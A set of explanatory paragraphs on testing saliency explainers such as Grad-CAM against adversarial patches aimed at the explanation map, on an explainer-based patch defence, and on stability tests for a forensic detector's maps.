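A test with an ordinary patch or perturbation estimates how often an explainer finds a cause that nobody has hidden. On VGG19, Grad-CAM would do well in such a test, with three quarters of its map inside the patch. The patches aimed at the map show that an attacker can prevent this success. The ordinary test is usually more relevant to a researcher who studies an ordinary classifier, while the test with patches aimed at the map is more relevant to anyone who uses explanations as a defence.

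*Concept-Based Masking* (2025) presents a defence against adversarial patches that uses an explainer to find the parts of a picture that most influence the answer, then covers them. The paper reports better results than the leading earlier defence, but acknowledges a key limitation, which is that an attacker who knows about the method might build a patch that misleads the explainer. Subramanya and colleagues' results suggest that this is a realistic worry, though they attacked a different explainer.

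A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. A single patch that Grad-CAM misses shows that it can miss patches, but an explainer that withstands one attack may still fail under a stronger one.

Stability tests don't require the evaluator to know what caused the detector's answer, so they can be run on ordinary recordings that the detector classifies correctly, which tests with adversarial errors leave out. They can show a forensic expert that two nearly identical copies of a recording may get different maps. To find out whether the explainer is at fault, the evaluator could hide the newly marked part in both copies. If this lowers the detector's score much more for the altered copy, the detector has started to rely on that part, and the change in the map is correct. If it makes little difference for either copy, the explainer has probably marked a part that the detector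 doesn't rely on.
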